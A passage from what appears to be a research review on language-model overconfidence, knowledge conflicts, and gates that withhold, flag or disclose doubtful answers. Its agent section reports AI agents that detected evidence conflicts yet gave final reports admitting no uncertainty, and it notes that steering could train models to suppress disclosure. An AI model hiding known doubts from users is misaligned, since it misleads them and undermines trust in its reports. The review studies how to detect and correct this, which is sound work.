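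A small set of components produced most of the overconfidence. In Qwen2.5-3B, they were mainly MLP blocks, which revise each token's vector without reading other tokens, in the last third of the model. In Llama-3.2-3B, two attention heads near the middle also contributed. The researchers weakened ten components in each model by subtracting a multiple of the average difference between the original and replaced answers. At the best strength, this cut ECE on a set of factual questions from 49.2 to 11.1 points for Qwen and from 57.0 to 2.0 for Llama. The reductions were smaller on multiple-choice exam questions, from 28.1 to 18.8 for Qwen and from 17.1 to 7.4 for Llama.

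These components seem to respond to whether the answer is the model's own, not to whether it is true. In one example, Qwen had wrongly given a man's occupation as "architect". The researchers replaced this with the true answer ("politician"), another wrong occupation ("priest") or an irrelevant phrase ("board game"). Across many such questions, all three replacements lowered the model's preference for high confidence ratings by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 logits, respectively).

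Weakening these components on every answer can therefore reduce general overconfidence but probably can't single out the errors. Zhao and colleagues used no gate, so their method could also lower confidence in correct answers. Platt scaling, a simple calibration method that fits a curve to convert stated confidence into a probability, achieved lower ECE. It reached 0.8 to 3.6 points in four comparisons, against 1.8 to 10.3 for the better of the researchers' two interventions. Platt scaling requires labelled answers but no access to activations. The researchers present their results mainly as evidence about how overconfidence arises, not as a better calibration method.

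Changing the prompt can also reduce overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* reports that six open-weight models gave up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence rating significantly reduced overconfidence.

### How often do models mention a conflict?

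A user who sees only a lower confidence score doesn't know what the problem is. If a document contradicts what the model learned, the user can check the disputed claim only if the model mentions the conflict. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, measured how often five recent models mention such conflicts without being asked: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

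The researchers took exam questions in health, psychology and economics and kept those that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another model wrote a convincing document supporting a plausible wrong answer. In the first test, the models read the document, chose an answer and justified it in two to four sentences. Across these questions and two older sets, only about a third of the justifications mentioned that the document contradicted what the model knew. GPT-5.4 mentioned the conflict most often. The psychology documents misled the models most, and the models mentioned the conflict least often when answering those questions.

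Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. But some, especially Gemini and Qwen, pointed out the contradiction and adopted the false claim anyway. Disclosing the conflict can help the reader even when the answer is wrong.

Mentions of the conflict appeared more often in the reasoning of Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek than in the justification a user would read. A gate for these models might not need a probe, because it could search the written reasoning for a conflict and add a note if the answer leaves it out. This wouldn't work as well for Claude, because mentions of conflicts appeared far more often in its justification than in its reasoning.

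In the second test, the models had to use the false document in a realistic task. One low-stakes request was to expand personal study notes on chest injuries, and its high-stakes counterpart was to update an emergency department's protocol. The models mentioned the conflict about equally often at both levels of stakes. The document's plausibility had a much larger effect. Nearly all responses flagged the conflict when the document was among the least plausible, but only about a quarter did when it was among the most plausible. The models therefore often failed to warn users about the falsehoods they were probably least likely to spot themselves.

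Luo and colleagues used no system prompt, so developers may be able to get more disclosure by asking for it in one. The models sometimes reported a conflict even when the document was based on the correct answer. Some of these reports may have been false alarms, but others could have been caused by mistakes in the generated documents.

### Agents that notice but don't tell the user

An AI agent can find a conflict early in a task and leave it out of a report written dozens of steps later. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, looked for this in four agent systems. Their main tests used questions that require many searches or calculations. They kept only questions that the underlying model answered wrongly without tools, and where it stood by its answer when asked to check, so any correct evidence the agent found would contradict the model's initial answer.

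Another model judged the record of each task and produced three scores:

- *Identify* measures how well the agent's comments before its final reply distinguish these questions from a comparison set without a known conflict. It is an F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms.
- *Solve* is the share of recognised cases in which the agent then made a new tool call and finished normally.
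- *Escalate* is the share of wrong final answers that admit some uncertainty.

On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0 on Identify but 0 on Escalate. It answered 55.2% of 116 questions correctly and acknowledged no doubt in any of the roughly 52 it got wrong, so a reader of the final reports could not tell that the agent had noticed a problem.

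The researchers then added a short instruction to consider other readings of the evidence and name unresolved conflicts. The table shows the results on MoNaCo, a set of questions that require information from many documents.

| Model used by the agent | Escalate: before | Escalate: after | Accuracy: before | Accuracy: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.6% | 60.7% | 30.1% | 23.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.9% | 60.8% | 8.3% | 3.7% |
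| Qwen3.5-9B | 16.7% | 44.9% | 26.9% | 25.9% |

The agents could express uncertainty when asked, but their accuracy fell. Sun and colleagues did not test whether the drops were statistically significant. Unlike an instruction given at the start, which can affect every step of the task, a gate that acts only on the finished report would leave the work unchanged.

Escalate covers only wrong answers, so the results don't show how many correct answers also received a warning. An agent that hedged every answer would score 100%. The judge's labels also matched the majority view of three human annotators on only 72% of final answers and 70% of intermediate steps.

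### Steering a model to disclose

Some models don't mention a conflict even when the prompt asks them to. In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) studied this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model. Each question came with two documents that gave incompatible answers, such as 1996 and 1989 for the year of the first Pokémon game.

While the model wrote its answer, a single direction in its layer 13 activations distinguished answers taken from the first document from those taken from the second, with an AUROC of 0.994. It worked just as well when the documents appeared in the opposite order. Steering along this direction also changed which document the model followed. The model followed the second document 51.5% of the time without steering, 74.7% when steered one way and 32.2% when steered the other way.

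It was harder to predict whether the model would mention the disagreement. When the prompt asked it to report any conflict, it did so on 35.3% of 1,500 questions. It took no side in 22.4% and gave one document's answer in the rest. The best signal for disclosure, at layer 17 just before the reply began, separated replies that disclosed the conflict from one-sided ones with an AUROC of only 0.77. The AUROC was 0.86 when only replies that took no side counted as disclosures.

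The researchers then took 109 questions on which the model had given a one-sided answer despite the request. The model apparently couldn't answer any of them without the documents, so its parametric knowledge was unlikely to explain the choice. Steering towards disclosure made the model acknowledge the conflict in 29 of the 109 cases. Adding a second vector, which pushed against settling on one side, raised this to 46, or 42%. In 27 of those 46 replies, the model took no side. In the Pokémon example, it had answered "1989", but with steering it reported both dates and explained that the documents alone could not show which was correct.

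This is the most direct evidence that changing a model's activations can make it disclose a conflict that its answer left out. Steering still left 56 of the 109 replies one-sided. Every question had contradictory documents, so the test couldn't show how often steering would make the model report a conflict between documents that agree. To prevent such false alarms, a gate would need a trigger that turns steering on only when the documents conflict. One candidate is the combined signal from the neurons that Assefa and Cho linked to the choice of document. That signal was stronger when the documents disagreed.

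Another difficulty is that the model's choice of document is clearest while it writes the answer, but the signal for disclosure is clearest before it starts. A gate that used both would probably have to let the model answer, check whether it chose a document without disclosing the conflict, and then generate the reply again with steering. Assefa and Cho suggest a simpler use of the document-choice signal: if it shows a strong choice between conflicting documents and the reply mentions no conflict, the system should treat the answer as contested. They also warn that the same technique could train attention to suppress disclosure.

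### Choosing an action

Disclosure suits cases where both sources may be right. Two documents can give different figures because they describe different years, or different people with the same name. If the model only lowered its stated confidence, the user would learn only that something is doubtful, and if it withheld the answer, the user would miss two useful ones. A good disclosure attributes each claim to its source and, if possible, explains the difference. Disclosure does little harm when the model's answer is correct, provided the conflict is real. But it can't help when the model has learned a falsehood that nothing contradicts.

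Lowering stated confidence suits work that a person will check. An accountant reviewing 200 calculations could start with those marked "no", and a correct answer marked "no" would waste a few minutes. PCHI fits this use because it doesn't need a conflict to act. The benefit disappears if nobody reads the confidence field, since the wrong answer is still there. It may also shrink if so many correct answers are marked "no" that reviewers start to ignore the mark.

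Withholding is safer when an error could do serious harm and nobody is likely to catch it, such as when an agent is about to send a payment or change a patient's dose. Software could block every answer that PCHI marks "no", for example, without relying on the model to abstain. This matters because Sadeghi and Becker found that steering towards "I don't know" barely affected confident errors. The signal still has to be right, though, and Hintsanen's gate let through most answers based on contradictory documents.

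A model can withhold an answer and still offer other help. Luo and colleagues reviewed 74 cases in which a model declined a task, and only nine had no output. In others, the model offered to draft a corrected version or listed ways to proceed. An agent could also pause and ask a person to decide, an option Sun and colleagues recommend building into agent systems. The operator would have to decide when the agent must pause, since the models Luo and colleagues tested flagged conflicts about as often in personal notes as in official documents.

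## How many correct answers does suppression cost?

Most confident answers are correct, so a gate that harms only a small percentage of the correct ones can still lose more correct answers than it stops errors. Whether the gate is worth using depends on the correction rate, the damage rate and the share of confident answers that are wrong without it.

### The break-even point

Let e be the share of confident answers that are wrong, c the correction rate and d the damage rate. For each confident answer, the gate stops e·c errors on average and harms (1 − e)·d correct answers. If stopping an error is worth exactly as much as losing a correct answer costs, the gate helps when

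e·c > (1 − e)·d

which is the same as

e > d / (c + d)

A gate that fires at random has c = d, so it helps only if more than half of the confident answers are wrong. A better gate has a lower break-even point because its c is much larger than its d.

PCHI, the gate that Li and colleagues built to turn an unwarranted "yes" into "no", is a good test case because its correction and damage rates are both known. Suppose software withholds every answer that PCHI marks "no". When PCHI acts at the last token on Qwen3-4B, it corrects 82.2% of confident errors and damages 10.8% of confident correct answers. The software would then withhold as many correct answers as errors if 0.108 / 0.930, or about 11.6%, of confident answers were wrong. The table also shows each setting's effect on 1,000 confident answers, of which 50 are wrong.

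| Model and setting | Correction rate | Damage rate | Break-even | Errors stopped | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, last token | 82.2% | 10.8% | 11.6% | 41 | 103 |
| Qwen, five earlier tokens | 63.3% | 5.1% | 7.5% | 32 | 48 |
| Gemma, last token | 52.5% | 11.6% | 18.1% | 26 | 110 |
| Gemma, five earlier tokens | 9.5% | 0.7% | 6.9% | 5 | 7 |

All four settings suppress more correct answers than errors. The setting in the last row has the lowest break-even point but suppresses very few answers, so a low break-even point alone does not make a gate useful.

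PCHI did better than this in its own test because errors were more common there. Nearly all of Qwen's answers were confident, and its expected calibration error was 21.9 points, which suggests about 22% of the confident answers were wrong. At that rate, the last-token setting would suppress about 181 errors and about 84 correct answers per 1,000 confident answers.

Even there, the better setting depends on how many of the confident answers are wrong. Switching from the five earlier tokens to the last token adds 18.9 points to the correction rate and 5.7 points to the damage rate. By the same formula, the switch helps only if more than 0.057 / 0.246, or about 23%, of the confident answers are wrong. If 15% are wrong, both settings help, but the weaker one helps more.

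### When an error costs more than a lost answer

Errors and lost answers rarely cost the same. If an uncaught error is r times as costly as a lost correct answer, the break-even point becomes

e > d / (r·c + d)

Suppose a wrong drug dose is ten times as bad as having a pharmacist look up a dose that the model had right, so r = 10. PCHI's last-token setting then does more good than harm if more than 1.3% of the confident answers are wrong, compared with 11.6% at r = 1. If 5% of the confident answers are wrong, this setting does more good than harm when r is above 2.5, and the gentler setting does when r is above about 1.5.

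This is a version of a much older result. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for deciding when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that if the penalty is 1 for an error and ε for withholding an answer, the system should withhold any answer whose probability of being wrong is greater than ε.

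If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a withheld answer a penalty of ε, withholding a wrong answer gains 1 − ε and withholding a correct one loses ε. The ratio r is therefore (1 − ε)/ε, which equals 1 when ε = 0.5. The break-even formula amounts to applying Chow's rule to all the flagged answers as a group, so the gate is worth using if the share of them that are wrong exceeds ε. In the example with 50 errors, PCHI's last-token setting flags about 144 answers, of which 29% are wrong, so it would be worth using if the penalty for withholding an answer were less than 29% of the penalty for an error.

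Under Chow's rule, a system should answer if its chance of being right is above a threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which sets the threshold at 80%. The system should answer whether the chance is 88% or 96%, so a probe for such a gate only has to determine whether each answer's chance of being right is above the threshold.

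Many developers would find it hard to say how bad a withheld answer is compared with a wrong one. They might instead set a maximum error rate and answer as many questions as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which withholds an answer when its probability of error is above a single threshold and sometimes chooses at random when it is exactly at the threshold. A developer who promises to answer 90% of questions is therefore implicitly deciding how bad a withheld answer is compared with a wrong one.

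The proof assumes that the system has the true probabilities, or can at least rank answers correctly by risk. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule does not give the best tradeoff when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which worked better on satellite and aerial images. A gate for language models might likewise need different thresholds for arithmetic and questions about documents.

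Chow's rule applies to each answer, so it also shows when to stop raising a gate's threshold. Zhu and colleagues tested SABER, their system for choosing between a document and parametric knowledge, at 19 thresholds. For Llama-3.1-8B, raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.50 withheld about 190 more answers per 1,000 questions, of which about 120 were wrong and 70 correct. Raising it to 0.95 withheld another 240, of which only about 75 were wrong. If withholding a correct answer is as bad as giving a wrong one, the first increase is worthwhile and the second is not, although both lower the error rate among the remaining answers.

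### Why better models make a fixed gate harder to justify

If a model makes fewer errors but the gate's correction and damage rates stay the same, the gate stops fewer errors and harms slightly more correct answers. The table shows this for PCHI's last-token setting.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 confident ones | Errors stopped | Correct answers lost | Share of flagged answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
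| 200 | 164 | 86 | 66% |
| 100 | 82 | 97 | 46% |
| 50 | 41 | 103 | 29% |
| 10 | 8 | 107 | 7% |

At 1% errors, an uncaught error would have to be 13 times as costly as a lost correct answer for the gate to pay.

The gate still makes the surviving answers more reliable. With 50 errors per 1,000 answers, the error rate falls from 5% of all answers to about 1% of those the gate lets through. The gate removes four-fifths of confident errors, but it also discards five correct answers for every two errors it stops.

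The actual error rate depends on the questions as well as the model. On Artificial Analysis' difficult recall test, roughly 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong, slightly above PCHI's break-even point. The rate is presumably much lower on routine questions. PCHI's correction and damage rates come from a much smaller model solving mathematics problems, so they may not hold for a leading model.

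The correction rate may also fall as models improve, because a larger share of the remaining errors may be self-consistent, and Tan and colleagues' probes were worse at detecting those.

Developers can respond by raising the threshold. Suppose a probe gives accurate probabilities when 22% of confident answers are wrong, and a new model then lowers the share to 5%. If correct and wrong answers otherwise look the same to the probe as before, the odds that any given answer is wrong fall by a factor of

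(0.22 / 0.78) / (0.05 / 0.95) ≈ 5.4

A probe score of 0.5 now means only about a 16% chance of error. To flag only answers that are more likely wrong than right, the developers would need to raise the threshold to about 0.84. This would spare many correct answers but also let more errors through.

### Applying the formula to conflict detectors

The same calculation works for gates that respond to conflict. MACI, the gate that Jiang and colleagues designed for questions with a false assumption about an image, reduced misled answers but also lowered accuracy on neutral questions. If preventing a misled answer is worth as much as keeping a correct neutral one, the gate does more good than harm when misleading questions make up more than about 9% of all questions for Qwen2.5-VL, 2% for Qwen3-VL and 26% for LLaVA-7B. The last two figures would change considerably if the researchers' second judge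 were used instead.

A gate that acts on individual tokens is likely to do worse. The detector that Tang and colleagues built catches 53.4% of conflict tokens and wrongly flags 11.3% of the others. At those rates, 17.5% of tokens must be in conflict for correct flags to match false ones. If only 5% are in conflict, about one flag in five is right.

The true share of conflict was below the break-even point in every part of the test. It ranged from 1.7% for Llama-3.2V, when image and text disagreed, to 11.8% for Ocean-R1, when the prompt contradicted parametric knowledge. If the detector's error rates were the same throughout, about one flag in 14 would be correct at 1.7% and about two in five at 11.8%. Conflict is probably even rarer in ordinary use.

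Part of the problem is that Tang and colleagues compare probes by how many conflict tokens each catches when it wrongly flags 10% of the other tokens. At that false-alarm rate, even a probe that caught every conflict token would break even only if conflict tokens made up 9.1% of all tokens (0.10 / 1.10). If they make up 5%, a detector's catch rate must be more than 19 times its false-alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary tokens would therefore have to catch more than 19% of conflict tokens, which might be feasible.

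The effect of a false alarm depends on what the gate does next. Slightly adjusting one token's hidden state may have no visible effect, but a gate that withheld the whole answer after a single flag would withhold almost every long answer.

### Does self-knowledge set a limit?

Better detectors would let suppression remove fewer correct answers, but there may be a limit to how good they can get. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) makes this argument about models that change their answers under peer pressure. In the experiments, a model answered a multiple-choice question, saw a summary of several peers' answers, and answered again. The peers always disagreed with the model's first answer and gave no reasons.

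Hu calls a change of answer harmful if the model abandons a correct answer and beneficial if it replaces a wrong one with a correct one. In one harmful change, Qwen2.5-7B first answered correctly that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat moves from the hand to the ice, then switched when three peers all chose the reverse. To block this change, a filter would have to detect that the first answer was right.

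According to Hu, the same is true of every such filter. Among the changed answers, telling harmful changes from beneficial ones is the same task as telling whether the first answer was correct. A filter that uses only the model's own signals can therefore do no better than the best estimate of correctness that those signals allow. Hu calls this the model's self-knowledge and measured it in six model families, where its AUROC ranged from 0.64 to 0.89.

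Hu tested three kinds of filter:

- **A confidence gate.** It caught about 95% of harmful changes, but only by blocking most of the beneficial ones. It did no better than a plain threshold on confidence.
- **A probe on hidden states.** Its AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83, within the range Hu had found for self-knowledge.
- **Steering.** Hu pushed activations along the direction associated with correct answers. This changed how often the models revised their answers, but at moderate strengths harmful and beneficial changes rose and fell together.

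Combining verbal confidence with two measures based on token probabilities lowered the AUROC by 0.05 on average compared with the best single signal. Taking more samples made little difference. For Qwen2.5-14B on TruthfulQA, going from 6 to 24 samples raised the AUROC only from 0.53 to 0.57.

If the scores of correct and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, a gate with an AUROC of 0.89 that loses 1% of correct answers stops about 28% of errors. Its break-even point, where it stops as many errors as it loses correct answers, is an error rate of 3.5%. With an AUROC of 0.64, a gate that loses the same share of correct answers stops only about 3% of errors, and its break-even point is 22%. Among 1,000 confident answers with 50 errors, the better gate would stop about 14 errors and lose about 10 correct answers, but about 36 errors would still get through.

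Hu's argument applies to any conflict signal computed entirely from the model's own activations, because the signal's ability to separate errors from correct answers is by definition part of the model's self-knowledge. Better signals are still possible, since the argument sets no particular value for the limit. Hu notes that the measured AUROCs are lower bounds because they reflect the best scoring rules found so far. A conflict score with an AUROC of 0.95 would show that the model's self-knowledge was better than Hu had measured, which is consistent with the argument.

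There is little sign of that yet. Qi and colleagues' conflict score predicted wrong tool choices with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.88, which is close to the top of Hu's range but not above it. It did so only for the kind of conflict they had trained the probe on.

A conflict with an outside source is different, because the source can supply information that the model lacks. Suppose a model and a database are each right 95% of the time and make their errors independently. If they disagree, the chance that the model is wrong rises from 5% to about 50%. The conflict signal is useful because it detects this disagreement, but the added information comes from the database, so the signal is much less useful if the database is unreliable. When the conflict is only between two answers that the model has partly learned, there is no outside information.

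Hu likewise concludes that adding information before a model revises its answer, for example by consulting an external verifier or retrieving evidence, is better than filtering the revision afterwards. The choice of peers also matters, since harmful changes were about 2.2 times as common when the peers all agreed on a wrong answer as when they disagreed with one another.

### What can a gate guarantee?

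A developer may want a promise about how often the surviving answers are right. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, offer one by adapting conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to set limits on future errors. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect n calibration questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and compute an uncertainty score for each answer.
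2. Choose the share of questions that the model should answer, 1 − α.
3. Set the threshold so that about this share of the calibration answers falls at or below it.
4. For a new question, give the answer if its score is at or below the threshold. Otherwise say "I don't know".

The method comes with two guarantees. The chance that the model answers a new question is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). The chance that an answer is correct, given that the model answers, is at least

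K·A / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1))

Here A is the model's accuracy on the calibration questions, and K is a lower bound on the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. So 1 − K is an upper bound on the damage rate, although it covers all correct answers, not just the confident ones.

For example, with 999 calibration questions, 70% accuracy, a target of answering 80% of questions and a K of 95%, the bound is 0.95 × 0.70 / 0.801, so at least 83% of the answers given should be correct. The gate would withhold at most 5% of the correct answers.

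These guarantees require the calibration questions and future questions to be exchangeable, which means that their order carries no information. This assumption fails if users start asking about new topics. The proof of the second guarantee also assumes that the model is deterministic, so it doesn't directly cover a model that samples its answers. The same proof treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the true accuracy, which is only approximately right for a finite sample. In a test on simple factual questions, both guarantees held at a wide range of thresholds.

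The guarantees also hold only on average over all questions. A gate could satisfy them and still let through every confident error caused by a misleading document, as long as such documents were rare.

The guarantee holds for any uncertainty score, but it is useless if the score is unrelated to correctness. The gate then withholds correct and wrong answers at the same rate, and the bound falls to about the model's ordinary accuracy. Xu and colleagues therefore built a score from the model's hidden states. It combines token probability with three geometric measures of the hidden state: how much the MLP blocks contribute to it, how far it rotates between steps, and how closely it points in the direction typical of questions the model gets right. They treat the MLP blocks as the main store of factual knowledge.

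On Gemma-3-4B, this score predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.86 across six datasets, compared with 0.53 to 0.71 for token probability alone. On average, 75% of the answers that passed the gate were correct, more than with any other score tested.

The score measures how strongly stored knowledge shapes an answer, not whether that knowledge conflicts with anything. A confident misconception might therefore look like genuine knowledge, although the score did surprisingly well on TruthfulQA, where it reached its highest AUROC, 0.86. Developers could replace it with a conflict score without changing the rest of the method. The guarantees would still hold under the same assumptions, but the bound would be useful only if conflict predicted error.

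### Moving a gate to new questions

A threshold that works on one set of questions may fail on another because the error rate changes, the signal weakens, or both. Jiang and colleagues chose MACI's threshold on their main dataset and applied it unchanged to a second set of misleading questions about images. On the main dataset, the gate achieved about 86% of the reduction in misled answers that came from always switching off the same attention heads. On the second, it achieved about 63%, probably because the probe missed more of the conflicts. The second set had no neutral questions, so the damage there is unknown.

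The threshold was chosen to maximise F1, a score that balances missed conflicts against false alarms. F1 depends on how common conflicts are in the test, and it doesn't reflect how much harm each kind of mistake does. A threshold chosen this way on a dataset full of conflicts may raise too many false alarms in ordinary use.

SABER shows how much a trained signal can deteriorate on a dataset left out of its training. Zhu and colleagues retrained it without one dataset and tested it on that dataset. Without abstention, the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 54.5% to 51.2% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. But on ConflictBank, which has long artificial passages unlike those in the other datasets, it fell from 79.7% to 54.3%. The model would have scored 69.4% there by always following the document. Zhu and colleagues expect the gap to shrink if the training data includes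 more datasets of this kind.

Signals that don't use activations have similar problems. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) describes tests where models checked their own answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen-1.5B had an error rate of 46.2% on the half of its answers with the highest average token probability, and 32.1% on the half selected by self-checking. But on TruthfulQA, self-checking helped Qwen-7B only modestly, and a score based on the summed log probabilities of the answer's tokens did better.

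Before switching on a gate, developers could have people check a sample of confident answers from real use. If 5% are wrong, a sample of 300 would normally measure the error rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. That is enough to show that PCHI's last-token setting would lose more than one correct answer for each error it stopped. It is not enough to show whether the gentler setting would do the same, because that setting breaks even when 7.5% of confident answers are wrong. The developers would also have to measure the correction and damage rates on the same kind of question.

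### Running cost and access

Running PCHI adds only a probe calculation and some multiplications to the model's normal computation, but preparing it takes a lot of work. Its probe needs thousands of labelled answers, and Li and colleagues point out that each new model or dataset requires its own probe and its own choice of layers.

SABER takes a lot of compute to run but comparatively little to train. Recording the hidden states for all four models took about 15 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for an hour), and training the predictors took less than one. Fine-tuning the same models with a competing method took about 72. Each new model also needs new labels, because the predictors must learn which questions that model gets right.

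The harm from withholding a correct answer also depends on what happens next. If a stronger model or a person can take over, the result is only a delay and a small expense, so a higher damage rate is acceptable. But if the stronger model is cheap enough, it may be simpler to send it every question.

Gates that read or change activations also require access to the model's internals, which users may be unable to buy. *Where's Waldo?* (2026) examines conflicts between what a model knows in different languages. It tests two remedies, one that switches off attention heads and one that retrains the model, but only on three open-weight models because both remedies need this access. A company that runs a closed model could build such a gate into its service, but customers without access to the internals would have to rely on stated confidence, repeated samples, outside sources or, where the service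 provides them, token probabilities.
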